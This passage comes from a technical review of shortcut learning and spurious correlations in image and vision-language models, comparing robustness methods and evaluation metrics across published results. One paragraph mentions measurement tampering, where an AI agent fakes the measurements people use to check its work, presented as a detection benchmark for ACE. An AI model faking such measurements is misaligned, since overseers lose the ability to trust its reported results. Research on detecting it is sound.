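| | SAGE | 93.5 ± 0.1 | 89.5 ± 0.1 | Luo and colleagues |
| | Standard training | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 | Daniels and colleagues |
| | ACE | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 70.9 ± 2.3 | Daniels and colleagues |
| CelebA | Standard training | 95.9 ± 0.1 | 39.2 ± 2.1 | Jeong and colleagues |
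| | Group DRO | 93.7 ± 0.3 | 85.7 ± 2.2 | Jeong and colleagues |
| | MEDRO | 92.2 ± 0.8 | 89.4 ± 1.2 | Jeong and colleagues |
| | Standard training | 95.5 ± 0.2 | 44.6 ± 0.3 | Luo and colleagues |
| | SAGE | 90.1 ± 0.2 | 85.7 ± 0.3 | Luo and colleagues |
| MetaShift | Standard training | 77.4 ± 1.8 | 64.2 ± 3.3 | Luo and colleagues |
| | SAGE | 82.3 ± 0.2 | 79.1 ± 1.8 | Luo and colleagues |

On CelebA, every method that raised worst-group accuracy also lowered average accuracy. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 46.5 points and lowered the average by 2.2 points. MEDRO and SAGE lowered the average more, by 3.7 and 5.4 points. The CelebA test set has 19,962 photographs, of which 180 show blond men. If blond men are the worst group, group DRO classified about 84 more of them correctly but made about 440 more errors overall.

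On Waterbirds and MetaShift, worst-group accuracy rose with little or no measured loss in average accuracy. Group DRO and MEDRO changed average accuracy on Waterbirds by less than the spreads, and average accuracy rose with SAGE and ACE.

Some of this difference comes from the test sets. If a method gains 20 points on misplaced birds and loses 2 points on the others, its plain accuracy rises by 9 points on the Waterbirds test set, where half the birds are misplaced, but would fall by 0.9 points at the training proportions. The MetaShift test set also lacks the correlation in the training data. CelebA's test set has nearly the same mix as its training set, so a loss on the common groups is easier to see.

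The Waterbirds averages for SAGE and ACE look like plain test accuracy, so they may hide a drop of this kind. Jeong and colleagues instead weight groups by their share of the training data, as Sagawa and colleagues do. Their reported average of 95.5% can't be plain test accuracy, because the smallest groups each make up 11.1% of the standard test set, and a worst-group accuracy of 23.5% would by itself keep plain accuracy below 91.6%. Group DRO also caused no measurable drop under this stricter weighting, which is better evidence that worst-group and average accuracy need not conflict on Waterbirds.

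The size of a gain also depends on the baseline. The three papers report worst-group accuracies of 23.5%, 51.1% and 73.2% for standard training on Waterbirds. Group DRO's 84.1% is a gain of about 61 points over the first baseline but only 11 over the last. ACE's 70.9% is a clear improvement on its own baseline but lower than the 73.2% Luo and colleagues got from standard training. Comparing gains across papers is therefore risky. Shared benchmarks such as SubpopBench, which test many methods under common rules, are meant to avoid this problem.

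Small differences between methods may also be unreliable. MEDRO beat group DRO by 2.2 points on the worst Waterbirds group, which could easily be chance with five runs and spreads of about 2 points. Its 3.7-point lead on CelebA is more convincing.

### The labels used for tuning

Most of these methods have tunable settings. MEDRO, for example, has a coefficient that controls how much the worst pairing counts. Jeong and colleagues found that average accuracy rose until the coefficient reached about 1, while worst-group accuracy peaked at a coefficient of 0.5 and then declined.

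Developers who choose settings by worst-group accuracy need group labels for the validation images, even when the training method uses none. A claim that a method "needs no group labels" may therefore apply only to training.

Tuning with group labels can account for a method's whole gain in worst-group accuracy. In Luo and colleagues' comparison on CelebA, Just Train Twice has a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% when tuned with group labels and 40.6% without them, which is below the 44.6% from standard training. Learning from Failure, which also uses a deliberately biased first model to find hard cases, drops from 77.2% to 24.4%. Luo and colleagues took these figures from earlier papers that give no spreads, but noise is unlikely to explain such large drops.

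Refitting the last layer uses the labels more directly, because the labelled validation images often serve as the balanced data. The details of the refitting also matter. The original method, which draws several balanced subsets and penalises unnecessary weights, has a published worst-group accuracy of 88.3% on CelebA. Luo and colleagues tested it with a single balanced subset of 728 real images and no penalty, and got 62.8%.

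Some methods work without group labels at either stage. MaskTune hides the parts of each image that a first model relied on most, then trains the model further. It reached 78.0% accuracy on the worst CelebA group. SAGE reached 85.7%, but it relies on outside models, using CLIP to find clusters and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to fill them in.

Most of SAGE's gain seems to come from refitting the last layer. Adding its synthetic images to the training data, without refitting, raised worst-group accuracy by only 4 to 6 points across the three datasets. Refitting the last layer on synthetic images alone gave 84.1% on Waterbirds with 312 images, 88.6% with 468 and 85.9% with 624. Someone without labelled examples of the failing group could not directly tell which size was best.

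### Two validation examples per group

Even with correct labels, there may be too few rare cases to tune on. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested correction methods with very little data, as might happen in medicine. (Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.) They used five sources of images:

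- Squares, where the label depends on the brightness of a small square and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- CelebA Smiling, with the opacity of an added watermark as the shortcut.
- CelebA Blond, with gender as the shortcut.
- Camelyon17, where the model looks for breast cancer in tissue images and the shortcut is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
- Follicles, where the model judges the maturity of ovarian follicles and the shortcut is their size.

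Each source has two versions, except Follicles, which keeps its natural proportions. Each version has 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matches the label for 98% of the images in each category, which leaves two minority groups. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut is informative for only one category, which leaves one minority group. Every minority group has 8 training images and 2 validation images.

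Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on each dataset and then tried to correct it in five ways. Two were last-layer refitting and group DRO. The other three use techniques for explaining a model's decisions:

- P-ClArC finds a direction in the network's representation that corresponds to the shortcut, and removes it.
- RR-ClArC finds the same kind of direction, then trains the network further with a penalty for responding to it.
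- CFKD changes each image until the network changes its answer. A teacher checks whether the true category has changed too, and the images where it hasn't go into the training data with their original labels.

Each cell below gives unbiased accuracy first and worst-group accuracy second, both in per cent, on held-out test images. The methods that need group labels received correct labels. The last row is a simple mean.

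| Dataset | Standard training | Last-layer refitting | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
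| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
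| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

Ordinary validation accuracy did little to reveal these failures. On symmetric Camelyon17, standard training reached 99.0% accuracy on the validation set, but 55.3% unbiased accuracy and 9.2% worst-group accuracy on the test set.

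CFKD had the highest unbiased accuracy on six of the nine datasets, but its teacher was a model trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, which gave CFKD information the other methods lacked. Anyone using CFKD in practice would need an expert who can judge the altered images reliably.

The older methods were at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender refitted the last layer on images the network had already seen, usually only 32 of them. In most cases the network already classified all of these correctly, so refitting had almost nothing to correct. Follicles provided 372 images, on which the network initially scored 81.6%, and refitting raised worst-group accuracy there from 48.1% to 70.8%. Delzer and Bender also started group DRO from the trained network instead of training a new one.

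Unbiased and worst-group accuracy sometimes changed in opposite directions. On symmetric Smiling, group DRO raised unbiased accuracy by 5 points but lowered worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 4.8%.

The two measures can also show how much accuracy the common groups lost in a correction. After group DRO on symmetric Squares, every group scored at least 50.3%. Since the four groups averaged 61.3%, the two common groups averaged at most 72.3%, down from nearly 100%. At the training proportions, average accuracy would be at most 72%, compared with the 97.5% that standard training scored on a validation set with those proportions.

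Choosing the settings was the other major problem. With two validation images in a minority group, the measured accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Misclassifying one of those images lowers unbiased accuracy by 12.5 points, compared with about a quarter of a point for one image from a large group in the symmetric version. A model whose true accuracy on a minority group is 50% has a one-in-four chance of getting both images right, so someone who tries a hundred settings is likely to find many that look perfect on that group by luck.

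This affected the results. For P-ClArC on asymmetric Blond, correcting after the first layer gave the highest validation accuracy, but correcting after the sixth gave the highest test accuracy. On Follicles, which had more validation examples, the chosen version of P-ClArC reached 76.6% unbiased accuracy, but changing one setting would have given 81.1%. RR-ClArC has more settings to tune and was especially erratic. Group DRO and last-layer refitting have few settings, so luck had less effect on which version was chosen. CFKD tracked how often the teacher agreed that an altered image had changed category, instead of using this validation measure.

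Delzer and Bender also tried to produce the group labels automatically with SpRAy, which clusters maps of the image regions that influenced each decision. The labels were consistently accurate only on Squares. In one minority group SpRAy identified in the Smiling data, only 20% of the images had the right shortcut label. For Blond, it produced no usable labels and tended to group the photographs by background colour.

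The study used one network design, and its tables don't show how much the results varied, so the exact ranking of the methods is uncertain. Its evidence about tuning is stronger because the same problem appeared across several datasets and methods.

### When the failing group is absent

If every waterbird in the training data is on water and every landbird is on land, there are no images from the other two groups to upweight or to include in a balanced subset. A first model that relies on the background also makes no errors that could be used to find such images.

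*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that this case is different in kind because the training data alone can't determine which task the developer has in mind. If the images and their labels, 0 and 1, stay the same but the task is to classify backgrounds, the background becomes the right feature to use.

Liu and colleagues supply the missing information with a broader category, here "bird". They use CLIP to find the parts of each image that match this word, and train the network to separate bird-related features from the rest. The final classifier uses only the bird-related features. Liu and colleagues report improvements over other methods, especially when new groups appear at test time. The approach should help less if the shortcut is part of the bird itself, because it only removes features unrelated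 to the broader category.

ACE differs in using unlabelled images from the setting where people will use the model. It first trains two classifiers to fit the labelled training data. It then finds the unlabelled images on which they are most likely to disagree, and trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on those images only. Ideally, one classifier learns to recognise birds and the other learns backgrounds. Someone then needs a few labelled examples to tell which is which.

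The user must also state a minimum for how often the two features disagree in the new data. On ordinary Waterbirds, where the training set contains some birds on mismatched backgrounds, ACE with a minimum of 50% reached 92.8% average accuracy and 70.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 84.7% and 51.1% for standard training. Bird and background disagree in half of the Waterbirds test images, so this minimum matched the true rate exactly. With a more cautious minimum of 10%, ACE's worst-group accuracy was 53.9%, with a spread of 12.8 points, so it was hardly distinguishable from standard training.

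Daniels and colleagues tested complete correlations separately, on six datasets that included altered versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They varied the share of new cases in which the two features disagree, from 10% to 100%, and measured how accurately the pair of classifiers recovered both features. The 10% version of ACE did best when the true share was 10%, but its advantage shrank as that share grew. The 50% version did best at shares of 50% and above, and did poorly below that. They used test labels to match each classifier with a feature, so the results assume that the final choice is made correctly.

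The true share is usually unknown. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising the assumed minimum until the validation loss gets noticeably worse. This worked well on artificial images and moderately well on more realistic ones, but they used test results to decide how much worse counted as noticeable. The classifiers may also learn to disagree about something irrelevant, such as a feature that is neither the bird nor the background.

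ACE was also tested on measurement tampering, where an AI agent may fake the measurements that people use to check its work. In the trusted training data, good measurements are completely correlated with good outcomes. On one of two tasks, ACE scored within one percentage point of the best method on a standard measure of how well a detector separates real successes from faked ones. The best method looks for measurements that contradict each other, but ACE doesn't need such contradictions.

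### Vision-language models

General-purpose models that answer questions about images are not trained on a single label that a shortcut could predict, but they make similar errors. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. They used GPT-4o and human reviewers to find errors that a misleading feature might explain, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. They then generated images with and without the feature, and kept a case only if adding the feature lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 percentage points or more.

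The resulting benchmark, SpuriVerse, has 124 kinds of misleading feature, each with one original image and ten synthetic ones. None of the 15 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, scored above 37.9% on the original images, while random guessing would score 40.7%. GPT-4o's score of 15.3% is low partly because the benchmark began with its mistakes.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two smaller models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, and tested them on kinds of misleading feature absent from the fine-tuning data. The table gives percentage accuracy on original misleading images and on ordinary questions.

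| Fine-tuning data | Llama, misleading | Llama, ordinary | Qwen, misleading | Qwen, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 ± 6.5 | 73.4 ± 3.4 | 35.2 ± 3.0 | 81.2 ± 1.8 |
| Original misleading images | 59.2 ± 7.8 | 66.5 ± 3.7 | 45.6 ± 7.0 | 81.4 ± 2.9 |
| Synthetic misleading images | 80.0 ± 9.1 | 56.8 ± 2.1 | 78.4 ± 3.2 | 67.2 ± 3.7 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 ± 6.4 | 71.2 ± 2.2 | 34.4 ± 4.1 | 79.8 ± 2.4 |
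| Synthetic misleading and ordinary | 71.2 ± 3.9 | 64.7 ± 1.1 | 64.8 ± 6.4 | 74.5 ± 2.6 |

Fine-tuning on synthetic misleading images roughly doubled accuracy on misleading cases, but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 17 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen. Average accuracy would therefore improve only if misleading cases made up more than about 30% of use for Llama, or 24% for Qwen. Adding ordinary questions to the training data reduced both the gain and the loss. The only gain without a measurable loss on ordinary questions was Qwen's smaller improvement after fine-tuning on the original images.

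Yang and colleagues suggest that the models lost accuracy because they rely on shortcuts to answer ordinary questions. This fits the earlier mathematical examples, in which a shortcut raises average accuracy. The models may also have learned a new shortcut during fine-tuning. The most prominent feature points to the wrong answer in every misleading example, so a model could learn to avoid obvious answers even when they are right.

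Changing the instructions reduced accuracy on ordinary questions much less. When Yang and colleagues told the models to describe possible misleading features and then answer without relying on them, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 16.1% to 41.9% on the original misleading images and fell by only 2 points on ordinary questions. Llama and Qwen each gained about 14 points on misleading images, with no clear loss on ordinary questions. Even the best of the three models got only 51.6% of the misleading cases right.

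## Comparisons of many models: do the measures rank models alike?

Training experiments usually compare a handful of methods. Other studies score hundreds or thousands of models on several measures and check whether the models that do well on one also do well on the others. If the rankings agreed, a developer could use only the easiest measure, usually average accuracy.

### What agreement between rankings means

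Each model is a point on a chart, with one measure on each axis. The Pearson correlation, *R*, runs from −1, when the points lie on a falling straight line, to 1, when they lie on a rising one. It is near 0 if there is no linear pattern. Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models have less influence on it.

The correlation between two measures depends on which models are compared. Weak models tend to do badly on every measure, so including many of them can produce a strong correlation even if the best twenty models show no pattern. A developer choosing between good models would then learn little from the correlation.

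Some of the agreement also arises because worst-group accuracy is one of the terms in unbiased accuracy. With four groups, a gain of 20 points in the worst group alone raises unbiased accuracy by up to 5 points.

A correlation between two measures across models does not show that raising one will raise the other. More pre-training data might improve both average and worst-group accuracy, which would produce a strong correlation. A developer could still raise average accuracy in a way that lowers worst-group accuracy, such as by making a model rely more on a shortcut. To find out what a particular change does, the developer would have to make that change, keep everything else the same, and measure both.

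### SubpopBench and the measures that disagree

*Change is Hard* (Yang et al., 2023) introduced SubpopBench, a benchmark that covers 12 datasets, 20 training methods and more than 10,000 trained models. Six of the datasets contain ordinary images, three chest X-rays, two general text and one clinical notes. For each method and dataset, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the best on validation data, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

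They classified each dataset by its main type of subpopulation shift. Without group labels, the methods improved worst-group accuracy fairly consistently when the problem was a spurious correlation or a rare label. The improvement was small when some attribute values were rare in training, and almost zero when some were missing.

The ranking of methods by worst-group accuracy alone also varies between datasets. Refitting the last layer gave the highest mean worst-group accuracy across the 12 datasets, 66.2% compared with 59.9% for standard training, but did worse than standard training on MultiNLI. Learning from Failure tied for first on the clinical notes, with 84.0%, but scored 13.7% on CheXpert, where standard training scored 41.7%.

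Yang and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy with other measures. Unbiased accuracy and class-balanced accuracy rose with worst-group accuracy, while worst-class precision, the lowest precision for any label, tended to fall as it rose. Several other measures had no consistent relationship with worst-group accuracy across datasets.

Precision can fall as worst-group accuracy rises. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease. With a high threshold, a model detects 25 of them and gives 10 false alarms. With a lower threshold, it detects 45 but gives 95 false alarms. If the sick and the healthy are the two groups, worst-group accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, while precision, the share of positive results that are correct, falls from 71% to 32%. Average accuracy falls from 96.5% to 90%.

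Yang and colleagues call this trade-off fundamental, which seems too strong. A model that gets better at recognising the disease itself can improve on both measures, and something similar happened in their Waterbirds results. The table includes LISA, a method that trains on blends of examples from different groups. Calibration error is the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, so lower is better.

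| Method on Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-class precision | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1% | 60.7% | 12.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 72.0% | 71.2% | 9.0% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 70.9% | 9.1% |
| LISA | 88.7% | 79.5% | 5.4% |

The correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-class precision is about 0.85 across eight of the methods, including these four. So the trade-off depends on the dataset, and perhaps on whether a method improves what the model recognises or only makes it more likely to predict a rare label.

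Yang and colleagues also list calibration error as part of the trade-off, because it falls as worst-group accuracy rises. But lower calibration error is better, so taken at face value, precision is the only measure they name that gets worse.

### Choosing a model by the wrong measure

A more practical test is to choose a model by one measure and see how far its worst-group accuracy falls below the best available. Training produces many versions of a model, and someone has to decide which to keep. Yang and colleagues chose versions using different validation measures, none of which needed group labels, and compared the worst-group accuracy of each choice with that of the best available version.

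The table gives the average loss in percentage points. AUROC measures how well a model's scores rank positive cases above negative ones.

| Measure used to choose | All 12 datasets | CheXpert | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Class-balanced accuracy | 3.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| AUROC | 6.7 | 10.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Average accuracy | 10.2 | 30.9 | 7.2 | 1.9 |
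| Calibration error | 17.9 | 20.3 | 11.0 | 20.9 |

Choosing by average accuracy led to a loss of about 31 points on CheXpert but only 2 on MetaShift, where the groups are closer in size. The CheXpert loss also varied between methods, with a spread of 25 points. Worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on whichever label the model handles worst, was the best criterion on 10 of the 12 datasets.

This is encouraging for developers who have no group labels. Some of the damage from tuning without them may come from using average accuracy rather than worst-class accuracy. But worst-class accuracy can still hide a failing group inside a large class. On CelebA, where blond men are a small part of the blond class, choosing models by worst-class accuracy lowered the result by 5 points.

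Models with high worst-group accuracy tended to have low calibration error when different models were compared. But calibration error was the worst criterion for choosing among versions from the same training run, where an early version might be well calibrated simply because it is unsure of everything and often wrong.

### Accuracy on the line

SubpopBench compares different measures on the same kind of data. Other research compares accuracy on data similar to the training data (in-distribution) with accuracy on shifted data (out-of-distribution), such as images from another hospital.

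Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found strong positive correlations between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data across a wide range of models. Their tests included variants of the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite pictures, wildlife photographs and an artificial task about the position of objects. This pattern is now called "accuracy on the line".

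Researchers usually convert each accuracy with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, before drawing the line. The conversion stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so that a rise from 50% to 84% counts about as much as one from 84% to 97.7%. The pattern holds if there is a slope $a > 0$ and a small tolerance $\epsilon$ such that, for every model $f$,

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f))\right| \leq \epsilon$$

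If $a$ is negative, better accuracy on familiar data goes with worse accuracy on shifted data.

Many people have taken the rising line as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. A model that relies on a shortcut should gain accuracy on familiar data and lose it when the shortcut stops working. If this happened often, the models that are most accurate on familiar data would not consistently be the most accurate on shifted data too.

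The weakness of this inference is that accuracy on shifted data is itself an average. Imagine three models and a shifted dataset with two parts:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Shifted data, larger part (60%) | 72% | 70% | 68% |
| Shifted data, smaller part (40%) | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| All shifted data | 67.2% | 72.0% | 76.8% |

The order of the models is reversed on most of the shifted data, but the overall figures still follow a rising line because large gains on the smaller remaining part outweigh the small losses.

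### Searching for subsets where the line reverses

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such subsets in real benchmarks. Their method, OODSelect, needs no group names. It works as follows:

1. Train many varied models on the familiar data, and measure each one's accuracy on familiar test data.
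2. Record which shifted examples each model classifies correctly, in a table $Z$ with $Z_{ij} = 1$ if model $i$ is right about example $j$ and 0 otherwise.
3. Choose a subset size $S$, and search for the $S$ examples that make the correlation between familiar accuracy and accuracy on the subset as low as possible.

Checking every possible subset would take far too long. OODSelect instead gives each example a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

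$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}},\, \text{acc}^{s}_{\text{shifted}}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

where $\text{acc}^{s}_{\text{shifted}}$ is the weighted accuracy on the shifted examples. The second term, whose strength is $\lambda$, keeps the total weight close to the chosen size. In practice most weights end up near 0 or 1.

Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. The image models ranged from AlexNet (2012) to vision transformers. The chest X-ray models were trained on four collections to tell whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested on a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. Camelyon17 supplied shifts between hospitals, and CivilComments supplied shifts between the identities that comments mention. The other datasets were PACS (training on photographs, paintings and cartoons, testing on sketches), VLCS (object photographs from several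 collections) and Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras in different places).

The table shows the largest subset for which the Pearson correlation was −0.3 or lower, the paper's threshold for a reversed line.

| Shifted data | Largest reversed subset | *R*, all shifted data | *R*, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
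| CivilComments | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The chest X-ray result is the most convincing, because both kinds of correlation were about −0.97 or lower on 40,000 images, 56% of the shifted data. For CivilComments, the correlation was reversed at 25,000 comments but back at 0.98 at 50,000, the next size tested, so the largest reversed subset could be considerably larger than 25,000.

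PACS and hospital 5 are much weaker cases. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that using rank correlations doesn't change their findings, but the rank correlation is positive for the largest subsets of these two datasets. A few extreme models may account for the negative Pearson correlations.

### Would a search always find a bad subset?

One objection is that a search through thousands of examples for a bad pattern will always find one. Even if there were no real reversal, and every example were at least as easy for the better models as for the worse ones, a search could still pick out examples that good models happened to get wrong and bad models happened to guess correctly.

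Such luck shouldn't carry over to other models, so Salaudeen and colleagues selected the subsets using 60% of the models, tuned the search on another 20%, and calculated the final correlations on the remaining 20%. The reversals persisted. They also tried splitting the models by family of network design, so that ResNets, for example, appeared only in the selection or only in the final test. This changed the strength of the correlation but not the conclusion.

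This answers much of the objection, but not all of it, because the final test used new models on the same examples that the search had picked. The test shows that better models tend to do worse on these images, but not that the pattern would appear in new images from the same hospital. Someone could check that by describing the subset and collecting more cases like it.

The search also did not find large reversed subsets in every dataset. On PACS, it could reverse the Pearson correlation for only about 6% of the images, and with a subset of 19% the correlation was close to zero. A search that could find large reversed subsets in any data should have found a larger one on PACS.

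Random subsets of the same sizes usually kept the positive correlation, but this comparison is less informative because the objection is about searching for subsets, and random sampling involves no search. Small sets of the examples that models most often got wrong had correlations near zero, since almost every model failed on them. Salaudeen and colleagues take this as evidence that OODSelect is not simply finding difficult or mislabelled examples.

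That comparison is not enough for mislabelled examples, because wrong labels can produce the reversal that OODSelect looks for without any spurious correlation. If an X-ray of a sick patient is labelled "healthy", a good model will usually detect the illness and be marked wrong, while a poor model may miss it and be marked correct.

Another experiment in the paper makes wrong labels a less likely explanation for most of the results. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models that had not been trained specifically for these tasks on the same selected examples. The models' accuracy on the familiar data and on the selected examples rose together, with correlations of 0.94 for chest X-rays and 0.62 to 1.00 for the other image datasets. If most of the selected labels were wrong, better vision-language models should have scored lower on them too. Salaudeen and colleagues rightly do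 not treat this as evidence that vision-language models are robust, because neither set of images is especially familiar to these models, or both might have been in their training data.

### What the selected subsets contain

For chest X-rays, patients with no abnormality made up 39% of the selected images and 38% of all the shifted images, so the search did not simply pick one label. The mix of patients did change in other ways, including sex, race and the presence of support devices. The share with a condition in the category "Pleural Other" rose from 61% to 68%. Salaudeen and colleagues report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the central part of the chest.

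These differences suggest that the subset has some medical meaning, but they don't identify the shortcut. Subsets of different sizes also overlapped more than expected by chance, which shows that the search is consistent but not that the examples share anything a doctor would recognise.

Salaudeen and colleagues used AI models to describe what distinguished the selected images, but judged the approach inconsistent. For PACS, the suggestions included extreme weather, although the shifted images were sketches. Choosing the images least similar to the training data, as measured by CLIP, didn't reproduce the negative correlations, so the selected images are not merely the most unusual ones.

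A correlation of −0.3 or −0.46 does not mean that the model with the best average accuracy is the worst on the subset. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a news article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, goes further, quoting co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi as warning that the best average model could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of new data. The size of a subset also doesn't show how many cases get worse, because a subset's accuracy is itself an average, and a large drop in one part can outweigh smaller gains in the rest. If accuracy falls by 30 points on a fifth of the cases and rises by 5 points on the others, it falls by 2 points overall, even though most cases have improved.

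The correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost. In the three-model example, it would be close to −1 on the larger part of the shifted data, where accuracy falls by just 4 points from the worst model to the best. Before rejecting a model because of such a subset, a hospital would want to know how many more patients the model would misdiagnose.

Still, the finding undermines the inference that a rising line means there are no harmful shortcuts. In the preprint's abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues call the positive correlation "often an artifact" of combining different kinds of examples, but in the version published at the NeurIPS conference they write "can be". The latter wording fits the evidence better. A 2023 study by Teney and colleagues, which they cite, had already found exceptions to the line on some real datasets by testing a more varied selection of models.

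### Benchmarks that cannot reveal a shortcut

Another explanation for the line is that in many benchmarks, the shortcut still works on the shifted data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, call a benchmark misspecified if its shifted data don't include a change in spurious correlations that would harm a model relying on them. Such a benchmark may test other kinds of robustness well, but it can't distinguish a model that uses the shortcut from one that doesn't.

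In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) derive how much the spurious correlation must change for a benchmark to work as a test. It must reverse in the shifted data or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise.

The table illustrates this with the two classifiers from the earlier example of a core and a shortcut measurement.

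| Cases where the shortcut agrees with the label | Classifier using the shortcut | Core-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (familiar data) | 90.0% | 84.1% |
| 90% | 87.9% | 84.1% |
| 81% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 70% | 79.5% | 84.1% |

If agreement falls only from 95% to 90%, the classifier using the shortcut still scores higher, so the shortcut appears harmless on the benchmark. The ranking reverses once agreement drops below about 81%. A ranking that survives a modest change in the data may therefore not survive a larger one.

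Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions for a useful test hold. They also found that most leading benchmarks still show it, including many of the image datasets in two standard collections, DomainBed and WILDS. On many popular benchmarks, standard training also achieves the highest accuracy on shifted data, which is surprising if those benchmarks are meant to give lower scores to models that rely on shortcuts.

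*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), describes a model that learned to recognise a collapsed lung partly from the tube used to treat it, an example much like the chest drains in CheXpert. The model would look reliable at a second hospital where most such patients already have tubes. Testing it on patients who haven't yet been treated would reveal much more about its reliability.

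The recommendation is to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line when testing robustness to spurious correlations, and not to average results across datasets. This is sensible for comparing training methods. But the proof doesn't show that every benchmark without accuracy on the line is a good test, since noisy labels or too few examples can also destroy the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

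Benchmarks selected this way are also unsuitable for estimating how common harmful shortcuts are. If researchers keep only the datasets on which shortcuts fail, shortcuts will seem to fail often. A rising line on data from a real second hospital is still useful evidence about average accuracy at that hospital, but it is much weaker evidence about a third hospital or about a small group of patients at the second.

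### Over 500 models and five kinds of reliability

The studies so far concern accuracy, precision and calibration. Reliability can include other things as well. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has summarised a study by the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory of more than 500 vision models. The models identified animal species, cancer in medical images or land use in satellite pictures, and the researchers scored them on:

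- accuracy on data like the training data;
- accuracy on slightly different data, such as scans from another manufacturer's machine;
- ability to recognise very different inputs, such as a new type of tumour, as unfamiliar;
- calibration;
- resistance to images that someone has altered to fool the model.

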